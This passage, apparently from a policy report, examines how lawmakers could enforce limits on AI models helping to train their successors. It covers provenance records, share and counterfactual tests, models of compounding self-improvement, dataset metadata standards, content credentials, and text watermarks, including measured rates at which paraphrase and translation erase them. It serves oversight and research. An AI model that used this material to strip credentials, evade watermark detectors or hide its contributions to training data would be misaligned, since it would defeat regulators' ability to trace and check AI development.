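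Suppose the same paragraph entered B's data twice, once from a person's website and once from A, which had memorised it. Its record is h + a. Setting a to zero leaves h, so the paragraph would have been in the data without A. Under Denning's join it would still carry A's label, because her rule cannot express alternatives. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* describes a semiring of secrecy levels that can. It assigns the stricter level when sources are used together, as in Denning's model, and the looser level when they are alternatives.

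Shorter records lose information. *PUG (2018)*, a framework for explaining why a query result is present or missing, reduces the record p³ + 2pqr to p when the user keeps less detail. Every derivation needs p and one needs nothing else, so p is enough to determine whether the result would survive a deletion. But the short record omits q and r, so if q stood for A, an inspector who had only that record would never learn that A took part. A rule on lineage therefore has to specify the level of detail, or companies will choose it themselves.

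The full polynomial doesn't record the order of events, which an enforcer might want. It treats "A rewrote the page and then the filter chose it" and "the filter chose the page and then A rewrote it" as the same product. Grahne and Thomo (2020), in *Provenance for Regular Path Queries*, get finer detail by recording the nodes that each path passes through. Storing provenance as a graph added only about 30% overhead in a data-sharing system called ORCHESTRA, according to Gatterbauer's course slides, *Principles of scalable data management*, which quote a talk by Tannen. Nobody seems to have measured the overhead for a training pipeline.

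In the algebra of Green and colleagues, a filter multiplies a record's provenance by 1 if it selects the record and by 0 if it rejects it. A page that passes A's filter therefore keeps the same provenance as before, with no sign of A, so the developer has to add a symbol for the filter.

### Reachability, share and counterfactual

A run fails the **reachability** test if the graph contains any path to it from a model that the rule counts as a predecessor. A computer can check this by visiting each node and link at most once, so the time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. A company that trains on 10 billion documents can manage a check of that size. If the items already carry labels, the check is a lookup. However, one missing link can make a run pass when it should fail.

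The **share** test asks what fraction of the run's input is model output. Give each item i a weight wᵢ, equal to its length in tokens multiplied by the number of times the run reads it. Let mᵢ be the fraction of the item that counts as model output, between 0 and 1. Then

share = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

and the run fails if the share exceeds a cap. This takes one pass through the data. The expensive part is setting mᵢ. For a rewritten page, which is only partly A's work, a rule could reasonably set it at 1 or at one half. Code and decisions have no place in the formula, because the run does not read them as tokens.

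The **counterfactual** test compares B with B′, the model that the same process would have produced without P's contributions. The run fails if the two differ by more than a stated margin on a stated measure. The measure has to be something like a test score, with a margin wider than the variation between repeated runs. Parameters are unsuitable because any change to the data alters them, and even a repeat with identical data may not reproduce them exactly. The rule must also specify what replaces the removed contribution. Removing A's 2 trillion tokens without replacement would leave B′ with less training data than B, whereas restoring the original web pages would isolate the effect of the rewriting.

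Each counterfactual requires another training run, which for a frontier model may double the cost. Testing every combination of ten contributions would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, runs. Developers can use small trials instead, as the Olmo team did for its mathematics data, but a difference in a small model may not carry over to a large one. Testing predecessors one at a time can also mislead. If A and C both supplied the same solution, its record is a + c, and removing either model alone changes nothing, so the enforcer has to remove both at once.

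By setting a to zero in a provenance record, an inspector can see which inputs would be missing, but only training without them can show what the model would have been like, so deletion does not replace this test. The share is also a poor substitute, since DeepSeek's set of reasoning samples was small but influential.

### A 25% cap on the 10-trillion-token run

Suppose the law caps model output at 25% of a run's input. The company declares the 2 trillion tokens that A rewrote, which make up 20% of the total, and passes.

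Now suppose that a fifth of the crawled text, or 1.4 trillion tokens, is undeclared model output. The fraction is invented, and real estimates depend heavily on the detector. Suppose also that the run uses the rewritten pages three times and everything else once, since developers often repeat their best data. A's pages then supply 6 trillion of the run's 14 trillion training tokens, counting repeats.

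| What the enforcer counts | Model output (trillion) | Total (trillion) | Share | 25% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared text, once each | 2 | 10 | 20% | Pass |
| Declared and undeclared text, once each | 3.4 | 10 | 34% | Fail |
| Declared text, as often as the run reads it | 6 | 14 | 43% | Fail |
| All model text, as often as the run reads it | 7.4 | 14 | 53% | Fail |

The training run is the same in every row. A law that specified only "25% of training data" would let the company pick the first row. Counting tokens each time the run processes them seems the better choice, because repetition changes what the model learns. But the company could still lower the declared share from 43% to exactly 25% by adding 10 trillion tokens of human text, without changing A's contribution.

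Provenance algebra gives the same figures. Write c for crawled human text, u for the undeclared model text, l for the licensed text, w for the web pages that A rewrote and a for A's rewriting. In trillions of tokens read, the run's input is

5.6c + 1.4u + l + 6wa

With every symbol set to 1, the sum is 14. Setting a to zero leaves 8, so 6/14 (43%) of the input depends on A's rewriting. Setting u to zero as well leaves 6.6, which gives the 53% in the last row.

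A also drafted the data loader, and every token passes through it. If d stands for that draft, the record becomes

(5.6c + 1.4u + l + 6wa) × d

and setting d to zero leaves nothing. By ancestry, all of B's input now descends from A, including books that people wrote a century ago. If A also wrote the page filter, the crawled text has another path back to A. The run fails the reachability test whatever the shares are.

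Setting d to zero is misleading for the loader, though, because that means assuming B would have had no loader. Without A, the engineer would have written one, perhaps in a few days, and B′ would probably be almost identical to B. Without the filter, the crawled pages would still be available, along with others that it rejected, so removing it would add text to the run. Nobody can say how much the 2 trillion rewritten tokens mattered without training B′ or a smaller stand-in.

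### Ancestry, autonomy and speed

The people who propose these rules fear AI systems that improve themselves without control, or too fast for anyone to respond. A critic could object that ancestry is the wrong thing to measure, since it is at best loosely connected to either fear. For example, one company might have a model rewrite web pages under close supervision, while another's model runs its own experiments and invents a better training method but adds no text to the training data. Under a 25% cap on tokens, the first company fails and the second passes, even though someone worried about loss of control would be more concerned about the second.

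The objection is right about the share test, but less convincing as an argument for testing autonomy or speed instead. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the conditions under which AI assistance to AI research starts to compound. The result depends on a "reproduction number", similar to the one for an epidemic:

R = χa / σ

In this formula, a is the gain in research productivity that a more capable AI could bring, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. χ is the "operational closure", the fraction of that gain that reaches the successor after testing, integration and training. If R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. With a = 3 and σ = 2, for example, a closure of one half gives R = 0.75, and improvements compound only if closure exceeds two thirds.

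Burtsev calls closure "a property of the development process, not simply of model autonomy". A company can have high closure with many people involved if they check and adopt the AI's ideas efficiently, while a model that works alone for weeks can have low closure if its ideas fail when tested. Speed is also an unreliable sign, because fast progress can come from more chips and researchers with R below 1, and a process that has just passed 1 may look like ordinary acceleration. Even a process that never compounds can matter. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, R stays below 1 throughout, and the feedback still brings artificial general intelligence forward by about 2.7 years.

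These results come from chosen parameters. Burtsev says existing evidence does not identify a, χ or σ separately, and assumes a curve on which closure starts at one half. A lineage graph would supply part of the missing evidence. If A proposes 200 changes and the engineers adopt 50, the graph can show which ones reached B. But adopting 50 of 200 changes does not mean that closure is 25%, because a single change may account for nearly all of the gain. Counterfactual tests are needed to find that out.

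Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a graph in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to link quantities such as algorithmic efficiency and AI capability. Each link's strength is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in the other. They multiply the strengths along each path and add up the paths, just as a provenance record does for joint and alternative sources. If the total from algorithmic efficiency to its own rate of improvement is above 1, progress accelerates without extra people or chips. They roughly estimate that a one-point rise on a standard capability index now makes AI research about 9% more productive, while self-sustaining acceleration would need 15%. They want companies to publish, among other figures, the share of technical advances that AI produced, which a company could not work out without some record of who or what produced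 each one.

They also distinguish research that AI could automate from research that it has automated, since a company may keep employing people for work that a model could do. S. 5493 concerns what AI could automate, which a lineage record alone cannot establish. Software can log much of what AI has automated as it happens.

The best argument for ancestry is that a computer can record it, for example by logging that the rewriting job used A. A person has to judge whether A acted autonomously, whether an engineer's approval was real, and what the engineer would have done otherwise. Companies and regulators will disagree about those judgements, but they can share the graph as evidence. If a complete graph contained no path from a predecessor to the run, no gain could have passed from one to the other and closure would be zero. But a path may carry almost no gain, so an enforcer could use reachability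 to clear a run, but not to condemn one. At present, it would clear very few runs.

### Other companies' models and cut-off dates

Someone still has to decide what belongs in P. If B learned from another company's model, B's developer might argue that no loop exists, because it did not use its own AI to improve its own AI. The developer also cannot supply records for a model that it only rents. A rule limited to a company's own models would be easier to follow, and it would also change the verdict on B. If only a quarter of the undeclared text in the crawl came from the company's own models, the share with each token counted once would be 23.5% instead of 34%, and the run would pass.

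Two companies could get around that rule by training on each other's output. Burtsev's model suggests that this gap would matter even if nobody exploited it deliberately, because improvements that spread between companies can compound across an industry even when no company's own loop compounds. Suppose two identical companies each have a reproduction number of 0.8 from their own work and gain a further 0.3 from the other's. The number for the pair is then 1.1, although neither company passes 1 alone. Another company's model should therefore count as a predecessor, but with a lighter duty on the developer, such as recording the model's name and version and the date of each request. The graph would then stop at the other company's node, and a regulator with access to both companies' records could join them.

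Without some limit, reachability extends backwards indefinitely. B descends from A, A descends from older models, and nearly all of them were trained on web pages that contain text by still other models. A cut-off date could make the test usable again. Lawmakers could treat any text captured before, say, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as human. If 4 trillion of B's crawled tokens are that old, the enforcer would only have to examine the other 3 trillion. The date would have to come from the archive that captured the page, because a website's owner can put any date on it. Some machine-written text would still be treated as human, since machine translations were common on the web long before 2022.

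Alternatively, the rule could exempt every model finished before the cut-off. This would end the chain at a known point, but a company could keep an exempt model running for years and use it to rewrite any amount of new text. Exempting only the output produced before the cut-off would prevent that, but it would give companies a reason to generate an enormous stock of text before the law took effect. The quality of that text would at least be limited to what the models that wrote it could produce, and any version revised by a newer model would need a new label.

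## Standards for documenting where a dataset came from

A developer that wanted to keep a lineage graph for B could record it in an existing format. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general format in 2013, and other groups have since produced formats specifically for datasets. Most of the newer formats describe a dataset as a whole, which makes them easier to fill in, but a single description of B's 10 trillion tokens would not help an inspector much.

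### The W3C PROV model

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) sorts everything in a record into entities, activities and agents, which are its terms for the item, process and agent nodes of a lineage graph. Entities can be files, physical objects or ideas.

Suppose an engineer ran a job in April 2026 in which A rewrote a crawled page. In PROV-N, a notation meant for human readers, the company could record this as follows:

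```
entity(ex:page, [ ex:captured="2026-03-02" ])
entity(ex:prompt)
entity(ex:modelA, [ ex:version="A-2026-01" ])
entity(ex:rewrite)
activity(ex:job, 2026-04-10T09:00:00, 2026-04-10T17:30:00)
agent(ex:engineer, [ prov:type='prov:Person' ])

used(ex:job, ex:page)
used(ex:job, ex:modelA)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:rewrite, ex:job)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:rewrite, ex:page)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:rewrite, ex:modelA)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:job, ex:engineer, ex:prompt)
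```

The first six lines list the nodes, and the rest list the links between them. Names starting with "ex:" are the company's own, and those starting with "prov:" come from the standard. The last line records the engineer as responsible for the job and the prompt as the "plan", meaning the steps the engineer intended the job to follow. If A had launched the job as a software agent, another link, `actedOnBehalfOf`, could show whose authority it was using. Someone enforcing a ban on models that change themselves "on their own" would want to know this.

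In a job that rewrites a million pages, the two `wasDerivedFrom` lines prevent the dependence explosion that would connect every rewrite to every page. W3C illustrates the difference between use and derivation with a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painting does not derive from that paint, even though the painter used it. PROV has no test for when an influence is strong enough to count as derivation, so whoever writes the record has to decide. A company could argue that A only tidied the page and leave out the line that derives the rewrite from A, and the record would still be valid. An inspector who also followed the `used` lines would still find A, but with many false connections.

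A valid PROV record can also be nearly empty. A `wasGeneratedBy` line may give the time something was created and omit the activity that created it. In the example above, the company defined its own attribute for the model's version, and another company might name it differently or leave it out. A law that required PROV records would therefore have to specify the mandatory fields, including the generating model, its version and what the model did to the item.

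PROV can record selection better than most formats. If A chose which crawled pages to keep, the company can record the filtering as an activity that used A and generated a collection. Each page in the collection keeps its own history, and A appears only in the collection's history. An inspector could then see that A selected the pages without mistaking them for A's writing.

PROV can also hold conflicting accounts of the same data. A named set of statements, which PROV calls a bundle, is an entity with its own recorded origin. If a data vendor lists a text as human-written and a later buyer finds that a model wrote it, an enforcer can keep both accounts and see who made each.

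Software can already produce such records during training. Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025), in *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, describe yProv4ML, a library that collects a run's input and output files, settings, and measurements such as power consumption, and saves them in a PROV format. It works alongside MLflow, a common tool for tracking experiments. They concede that developers seldom keep such records, because setup takes work, the volume of data can slow a run down, and the benefits come later if at all. Most existing trackers also save their logs in proprietary formats, which makes the logs hard to combine.

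### A short list of fields for a whole dataset

The Data & Trust Alliance, a non-profit consortium of large companies, wanted documentation that a busy data team would fill in. It first proposed eight standards, then cut them to three, called source, provenance and use. According to CMSWire, a trade publication, the three standards contain 22 fields, and the alliance intended the metadata to travel with a dataset as people share and transform it.

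IBM helped to write the standards and tested them on its own process for approving datasets. OASIS, the standards body that has since taken over the work, reports in its *Call for Participation* that IBM's processing time fell by 58% for data from outside the company and by 62% for its own data. But IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) attributes part of the improvement to other changes the company made at the same time. IBM also reports that public information about a dataset's origin can be wrong or missing, so staff have to find the details by hand.

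One of IBM's suggestions concerned a draft field that required the developer to state whether data had been anonymised. Answering correctly requires knowing several legal definitions, so IBM proposed asking for the name of the anonymisation tool instead. By the same reasoning, a field for the name of the generating model would be better than one for whether the data are "synthetic". People could disagree about whether that word covers Olmo 3's transcribed PDFs even though they would agree on which program transcribed them.

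The alliance's early draft took the other approach, with a field for "generation method". CMSWire gives "machine-generated" as a possible answer. That answer would separate A's rewrites from sensor readings but not from other models' output. In the talk *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, Bobbit, a co-chair of the OASIS committee, lists the standard's baseline information. It includes a unique identifier, the issuer, the creation date and the "method", but no separate entry for a model or its version.

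The committee's charter provides for tags "down to database, table, and column levels". Training text often sits in a single column of a very large table, with one document per row. If A wrote a third of the rows, the column's tag still has to cover all of them. A developer can avoid this by keeping model-written and human-written text in separate tables, but only until a later job combines the tables.

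OASIS originally expected the committee to finish by late 2025, but its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened the first draft specification to public review in May 2026, with comments due by 12 June. A separate international standard on data provenance has reached its final draft. DIN, the German standards institute, dates that draft to July in its catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC FDIS 5181 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026).

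### Bills of materials and Croissant

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, so its owner can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. Such a list is long for AI. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examined 48 open-source projects that AI developers commonly use and found that the projects depend on 11,508 software packages. The two main formats for these lists, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security organisation OWASP, have both added ways to list models and datasets.

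In SPDX 3.0, a dataset's entry has fields for its size, collection process, preprocessing and known biases. None is specifically for a generating model, but the developer can list A separately, with its version, and connect it to the dataset through a relationship called "generates". CycloneDX has a "pedigree" field for a component's ancestors. Programmers use it for modified copies of software, but it could also point to a model. In either format, somebody has to enter the link. A developer could in principle list every document as a component, but bills of materials were not designed to hold 10 billion entries.

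Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes a dataset's files and the columns inside them so that training software can load them automatically. A developer can record the origin of each row by adding a column with the name and version of the model that wrote it, or "none", and then describing that column in Croissant. The format does not require such a column, and two developers who add one may use different names for it.

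| Format | Place for the generating model | Level | After a merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROV | An entity or agent, with a version attribute | Anything, including single documents | Links still work if the identifiers survive |
| Data & Trust Alliance and OASIS | "Method", with categories such as "machine-generated" in an early draft | Database, table or column | Someone has to describe the new dataset |
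| SPDX 3.0 | A linked entry for the model | Dataset | The new entry can link to the old ones |
| CycloneDX | An ancestor in the "pedigree" field | Dataset | The new entry can link to the old ones |
| Croissant 1.0 | A column that the developer adds | Dataset, with a description of each column | The column survives if the merging program keeps it |

Links between datasets are probably enough for a rule that depends on which predecessors took part. A share test also needs at least a token count for each link, and separate counts of human and model text for any dataset that mixes them.

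### Disclosures under European and Californian law

Two laws already require developers to disclose information about their training data. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models must publish a summary of the training data, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. In the template's section on synthetic data, the company states whether it used AI to create training data or had someone do so on its behalf. If so, it also lists the kinds of data created and the models used, naming any that are on the market.

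An honest entry for B would state that A had generated text. That would establish a path from A to B, which is enough for a rule that covers any use of model output but not for applying a 25% cap. Companies report the total size of their text data in one of three bands, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. B would fall in the same band as a model trained on a ten-thousandth as much text, and the template does not require a figure for the synthetic part. The 1.4 trillion tokens of undeclared model text in B's crawl would count as web data. The summary covers only training content, so it would omit A's draft of the data loader and its recommended setting.

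Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI offered to people in the state to post documentation that includes whether they used "synthetic data generation" in development. They may explain why, but they don't have to name a model or give an amount. The law defines the term as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. A simple program that fills in templates might meet that definition, so a developer might answer "yes" without having used a model to generate data. A developer that trained on web pages rewritten by a model could also answer "no", arguing that a rewritten page is not artificial data. xAI sued California over the law in December 2025, arguing that it would force developers to reveal trade secrets. A requirement to publish a model-by-model breakdown would presumably meet the same objection.

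Neither law requires anything as detailed as the Olmo team's table of token counts by source.

### What audits found

Licences are the best evidence of how well dataset metadata survives copying, because a company that gets them wrong can be sued. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. It traced each dataset to its original sources and compared the licences it found with those listed on popular hosting sites. The sites listed no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they listed were wrong.

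The group later extended the work to speech and video and traced datasets back to the ones they were built from. Fewer than a third of the datasets had a restrictive licence, but over 80% of the source content in widely used ones carried a restriction on commercial use. This gap is hard to explain unless restrictions often disappear when someone builds a new dataset from an old one, though it is not an error rate, because the first figure counts datasets and the second counts content. The group also found that web-crawled, synthetic and social media material had overtaken all other sources of training data since 2019.

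Neither audit measured how often a dataset's description names the model that generated it, so their relevance to a loop-closure rule is an inference. A licence is a single label for a whole dataset, and company lawyers look for it. The name of a model that rewrote some of the documents is more detailed and fewer people need it, so it would probably be lost sooner. A rule with penalties could change that, but only for datasets made after it took effect.

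It can also be impossible to trace a dataset forwards to the models trained on it. Cesarano and Monperrus describe LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion images with captions, in which Stanford researchers found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material. Developers had trained Stable Diffusion and many other image generators on it, and nobody could produce a complete list of these models. An enforcer who found undeclared output from A in a public dataset would have the same problem finding A's successors.

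### How a document loses its origin

Some information about the data's origin is lost before a developer starts to process it. The owner of an outside source can change its format, content or cleaning rules without telling anyone. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the change enters the dataset unnoticed unless the developer records the state of the source when collecting from it. The completeness of this first record limits how far back anyone can trace the data later.

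Deduplication removes repeated text because a model learns little from a tenth copy of an article. When the same paragraph came from both a person's website and A, the program usually deletes one copy along with its metadata, so the record no longer lists one of the two sources. To keep both sources on record, the developer has to attach both identifiers to the remaining copy.

Chunking cuts documents into pieces of a convenient length. A web page may have a note at the bottom saying that an AI system wrote it, but after chunking only the last piece contains the note. Developers also join short documents to fill a fixed-length sequence, so a single sequence can hold a person's recipe, half of A's exam questions and the start of a court judgment. A label on the original file then no longer corresponds to any single training sequence.

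Blending then combines many datasets in chosen proportions. Developers can save a fixed version of the result with tools such as DVC and lakeFS, so an inspector can confirm that a training run used that version. But if the blended files hold only text, the saved version does not show which documents A wrote.

The remedy for all of these losses is to give each document an identifier when it arrives and make every program pass that identifier on. The storage this takes can be estimated for B. Of its 10 billion documents, A rewrote 2 billion and 7 billion came from the crawl. Suppose the crawl originally held three copies of each page, the run reads sequences of 8,000 tokens, and an identifier takes 16 bytes.

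| What the developer stores | Entries (billion) | Bytes each | Total (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identifier for each document | 10 | 16 | 160 |
| The original page and the job behind each rewrite | 2 | 32 | 64 |
| Identifiers of deleted duplicates | 14 | 16 | 224 |
| Document, start and length for each piece in a sequence | 11.25 | 24 | 270 |

The identifiers total 718 gigabytes. The text takes about 40 terabytes at four bytes per token, so the identifiers add less than 2%. Storing them would cost about $17 a month at 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, a common price for cloud storage. Each job needs to store details that many documents share, such as the prompt and the version of A, only once. Even a separate 1,000-byte record for every document would take only 10 terabytes, or about $230 a month.

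Storage is therefore a weak excuse for not keeping identifiers. Changing the software is the larger obstacle, because a single script that reads labelled documents and writes out plain text strips the identifiers from everything it processes. Padovani and colleagues note that developers often prepare data with improvised steps they cannot later reconstruct. Such scripts are common in research, and a company would have to find and fix all of them, or forbid their use on data meant for a large training run.

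An identifier also links a document only to what somebody knew about it when it arrived. For the undeclared model text in B's crawl, that would be just a web address and a capture date, unless the file itself carried evidence of how it was made.

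## Content credentials and watermarks on model output

Companies that offer AI models have begun to attach signed metadata to the files their models produce and to embed hidden statistical patterns in the text, partly because the European Union, China and California now require some form of marking. A developer could use these marks to find model output in a web crawl, but the metadata is seldom still attached by the time a document is used for training, and the patterns fade when someone rewrites the text.

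### What a content credential contains

A content credential is signed metadata, attached to a file, that states who or what made and edited the file. The main format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards group under the Linux Foundation. Suppose A draws a diagram and the company's software attaches a credential to the image. In the format that C2PA (2026) specifies, this takes five steps:

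1. The software writes a set of statements about the file, called assertions. One of them lists the actions that produced the file, with a code for the source type. The code `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` means that a trained model generated the content, and a separate code covers human work to which a model added something.
2. Another assertion lists the ingredients, which are the files that went into this one. An ingredient can be the earlier version of an edited file, a picture placed inside a larger one, or an input to a model, such as a prompt. If an ingredient has its own credential, the software copies that in, so the history accumulates.
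3. The software computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if any byte of the file changes. It leaves out the bytes that hold the credential and stores the hash as a further assertion, which binds the credential to this particular file.
4. It then computes a hash of each assertion and puts all of these hashes into one document, called the claim, together with its own name and version.
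5. Finally, it signs the claim with the company's private key and attaches a certificate that identifies the company.

Anyone who receives the diagram can run the checks in reverse, from the signature to the assertions to the file. If someone has changed a pixel or the source type, a hash no longer matches. But if someone has removed the whole credential, there is nothing to check, so a missing credential is not evidence that a person made the file.

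The signature proves that the holder of the key made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but a company could still sign a false statement that an employee drew the diagram. The company could not quietly change its story afterward, which may be the main value of a signature to an enforcer. The ingredient lists would also help, because each one supplies links for a lineage graph.

### A credentialed page on its way to training

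C2PA designed its format for images, audio and video, which have room for metadata. Version 2.3 of the standard, published in January 2026, extended the format to plain text documents. According to the software package *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, version 2.4 defines three methods for text. A web page can hold the credential in a script element or link to it. Source code and configuration files can hold it in a block of comments. For text with no structure, the software converts the credential into invisible characters that stay in the text when someone copies and pastes it.

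The invisible characters are variation selectors, which normally determine which form of the preceding character a computer displays. A 2026 Unicode Consortium document objects that C2PA's scheme uses valid characters in a way that violates the rules for them.

If a company publishes an article that its model wrote and puts the credential in a script element at the top of the web page, a crawler that saves the full page also saves the credential. C2PA allows publishers to store the credential elsewhere for formats that cannot embed one. In that case, the crawler would save at most a pointer, and the credential might be gone by the time anyone followed it.

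The developer then runs a program that extracts the article and discards menus, scripts and page headers. This usually discards the credential too, since it sits outside the extracted text. Saving the credential separately would help only partly, because its hash covers the whole page and will not match the extracted paragraphs. An inspector could verify it only if the developer had also kept the original page.

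Invisible characters would get through extraction, but the developer has a good reason to delete them. Each byte of the credential becomes one character, and most of those characters take four bytes to store. A 5,000-byte credential therefore adds almost 20,000 bytes to a 1,000-token article that itself takes about 4,000 bytes. A tokeniser, the program that converts text into the numbered units a model reads, might turn the invisible characters into thousands of meaningless tokens. It outputs a list of numbers with no place for metadata, so a credential that survived until then would either become noise or be lost.

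To avoid the loss, the developer can check the credential when the page arrives and copy the signer, the source type and any model name into the document's lineage record. The document's identifier then links the document to this information through the remaining steps.

A company can also use credentials for its own output, and one credential can cover many documents. If A rewrote 2 billion pages, the company could sign a single credential for a 64-gigabyte file that lists a 32-byte hash of each page. An inspector could then hash any document from the saved dataset and look for the result in the list, but changing a single character in the document would prevent a match.

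### The red-green watermark

A watermark is a statistical pattern that software places in model output so that a matching test can detect it later. The pattern is part of the wording, so it survives the extraction and tokenising that destroy a content credential.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the best-known watermarking scheme for text in 2023. A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary at each position. Before the software picks a token, it feeds a secret key and the few preceding tokens into a random number generator, which colours part of the vocabulary green and the rest red. The software then adds a small bonus, δ, to the score of every green token, so the finished text contains more green tokens than chance would produce. The colours change from one position to the next, and a reader sees nothing unusual.

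The detector needs the key but not the model. It recomputes the colours at each position and counts the green tokens. Text from any other source should be green at about the rate that chance predicts, as *BiMark* (2025) explains, because its writer chose the words without reference to the key. The follow-up paper *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the score as

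z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens tested, g is how many of them are green, and γ is the fraction of the vocabulary that the generator colours green each time. The numerator is the excess of green tokens over the expected number, γT. The denominator is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the count typically strays from γT by luck.

Suppose γ = 0.5 and A writes 200 tokens, of which 130 are green. The number expected by chance is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z = 30/7.1 = 4.2. About one in 90,000 human-written texts would score that high. If someone rewords the passage and a third of the excess remains, 110 tokens are green and z falls to 1.4, which roughly one in 13 human-written texts would reach.

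More text can make up for the loss. The excess grows in proportion to the text's length T, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of T, so z triples when the text is nine times as long. If the excess per token falls to a third of its original value, reaching a z-score of 4.2 takes about 1,800 tokens.

| Text tested (γ = 0.5) | Tokens | Green | Excess | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
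| A's text, unchanged | 200 | 130 | 30 | 4.2 |
| The same text, reworded | 200 | 110 | 10 | 1.4 |
| A longer reworded text | 1,800 | 990 | 90 | 4.2 |
| A's 200 tokens inside a longer human page | 1,000 | 530 | 30 | 1.9 |

Even a score of 4.2 is weak evidence if the enforcer tests enough documents. If people had written all 7 billion documents in B's crawl, about 78,000 would reach that score by chance. The real number would probably be higher, since *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the z-score produces more false positives in practice than theory predicts.

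Unlike a member of the public checking one article, an enforcer can also pool documents, so no single document has to be conclusive. Suppose a vendor sells a dataset of 100 million tokens as human-written, but 1% of it is A's unaltered text, with green tokens at the rate above. The dataset would have 150,000 more green tokens than expected from human-written text, with a standard deviation of 5,000, so z is 30. If rewording leaves a third of the excess, z is still 10.

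Pooling also magnifies small errors. If ordinary text happened to be 50.05% green under this key, a dataset of that size with no text by A would also score 10. This can happen because common phrases recur thousands of times, and each one is green or red by chance. The detector can reduce the problem by counting each phrase once, and the enforcer should run the same test on a similar dataset known to be human-written.

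### SynthID-Text

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, is probably the most widely deployed text watermark whose workings are public. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) reports that Google has built it into Gemini and released a version for open models. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Claude uses a variant of SynthID-Text.

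SynthID-Text chooses each word through a tournament between words the model has proposed, rather than by giving a bonus to a list of words. In the simplest version, the software draws two candidates from the model's usual probabilities and uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign each a 0 or a 1. It outputs the candidate with the higher number, or picks at random if they tie. About half of the words in ordinary text carry a 1, but when the two candidates are different words, the winner carries a 1 about three times in four. The full scheme runs several rounds with different numbers, and the detector checks whether their average over the text is unusually high.

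Averaged over all possible keys, each word's probability under the watermark equals the probability that the model gave it. Anthropic therefore says that the watermark changes only the source of randomness, and it reports no effect on quality in its own tests. Google served watermarked answers to some Gemini users, and their ratings did not differ significantly from those for unwatermarked answers.

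Each company has its own key, so Anthropic can test whether Claude probably helped with a text, but not whether Gemini or ChatGPT did. An enforcer would need a detector from every major provider to find out which models had contributed to B's crawl. Anthropic also says that its test can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, though many rules would treat the two differently.

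The watermark covers output from Anthropic's API, which is how another company would buy Claude's answers for distillation. But Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that one model, Sonnet 4.6, may not mark its text reliably if the customer changes certain sampling settings, including temperature, which controls how varied the output is. Developers often adjust temperature when they want many different answers to the same question, as in rejection sampling.

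### How much survives rewriting

Test results for SynthID-Text vary widely with the setup. *SAMark* (2026) compared it with other watermarks on text from two models, with the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. On a collection of web text, the detector found 99.2% and 100% of the unaltered watermarked passages. It found 44.1% and 42.9% after one kind of document-level paraphrase, and 25.1% and 22.6% after another. The paper presents a competing watermark that held up better in most of its tests, so these figures are worth replicating independently.

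The detector setting in those tests would also flag far too many human-written documents in a crawl. At a 1% false positive rate, it would wrongly flag 70 million documents if people had written all 7 billion. A stricter setting would produce fewer false alarms but would also miss more of the paraphrased texts.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that paraphrasing removed the mark from 58 of the 59 SynthID texts in which the detector had found one. The detector also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts, or 5.4%. However, the test used a research toolkit's version of SynthID, whose detector found the mark in only 20% of marked texts even before paraphrasing. The results are therefore weak evidence of how Gemini's or Claude's watermark would perform.

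The same paper cites 2025 measurements in which SynthID's detection rate fell to 49.8% after paraphrase and 23.2% after translation, which are closer to the *SAMark* figures. The better measurements suggest that a detector that examines documents one at a time misses between half and three quarters of marked documents after paraphrase, and about as many after translation as after the harsher paraphrases.

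Anthropic describes how ordinary editing and mixing human and model text affect the mark, but gives no rates. Light edits probably leave some of the mark, while a rewrite that replaces every word removes it. If Claude only corrects the grammar of a person's essay, the mark can exist only in the corrections, and there may be too few of them to detect it. Similarly, a transcription, such as the text of Olmo 3's academic PDFs, would probably carry hardly any mark, because the page image determines nearly every word. That would suit a rule that exempts transcription.

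A translation by Claude carries Claude's watermark, because Claude chose every word. A watermark thus tends to identify the last model to write the text. If model A writes a page and another company's model, C, rewrites it, the new page may carry only C's watermark, whereas a lineage graph would label it {A, C}. A model that scores or selects pages people wrote leaves no watermark on them.

### Why code carries weaker marks

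All of these schemes work only where the model has more than one plausible next word. With δ = 2 in the red-green scheme, if two words are equally likely and only one is green, the bonus raises the green word's probability from 50% to 88%. If a red token has a probability of 99.9%, the bonus raises the combined probability of all other tokens from 0.1% to at most 0.7%. In that case, both candidates in SynthID-Text would nearly always be the same word, so the tournament would have no effect.

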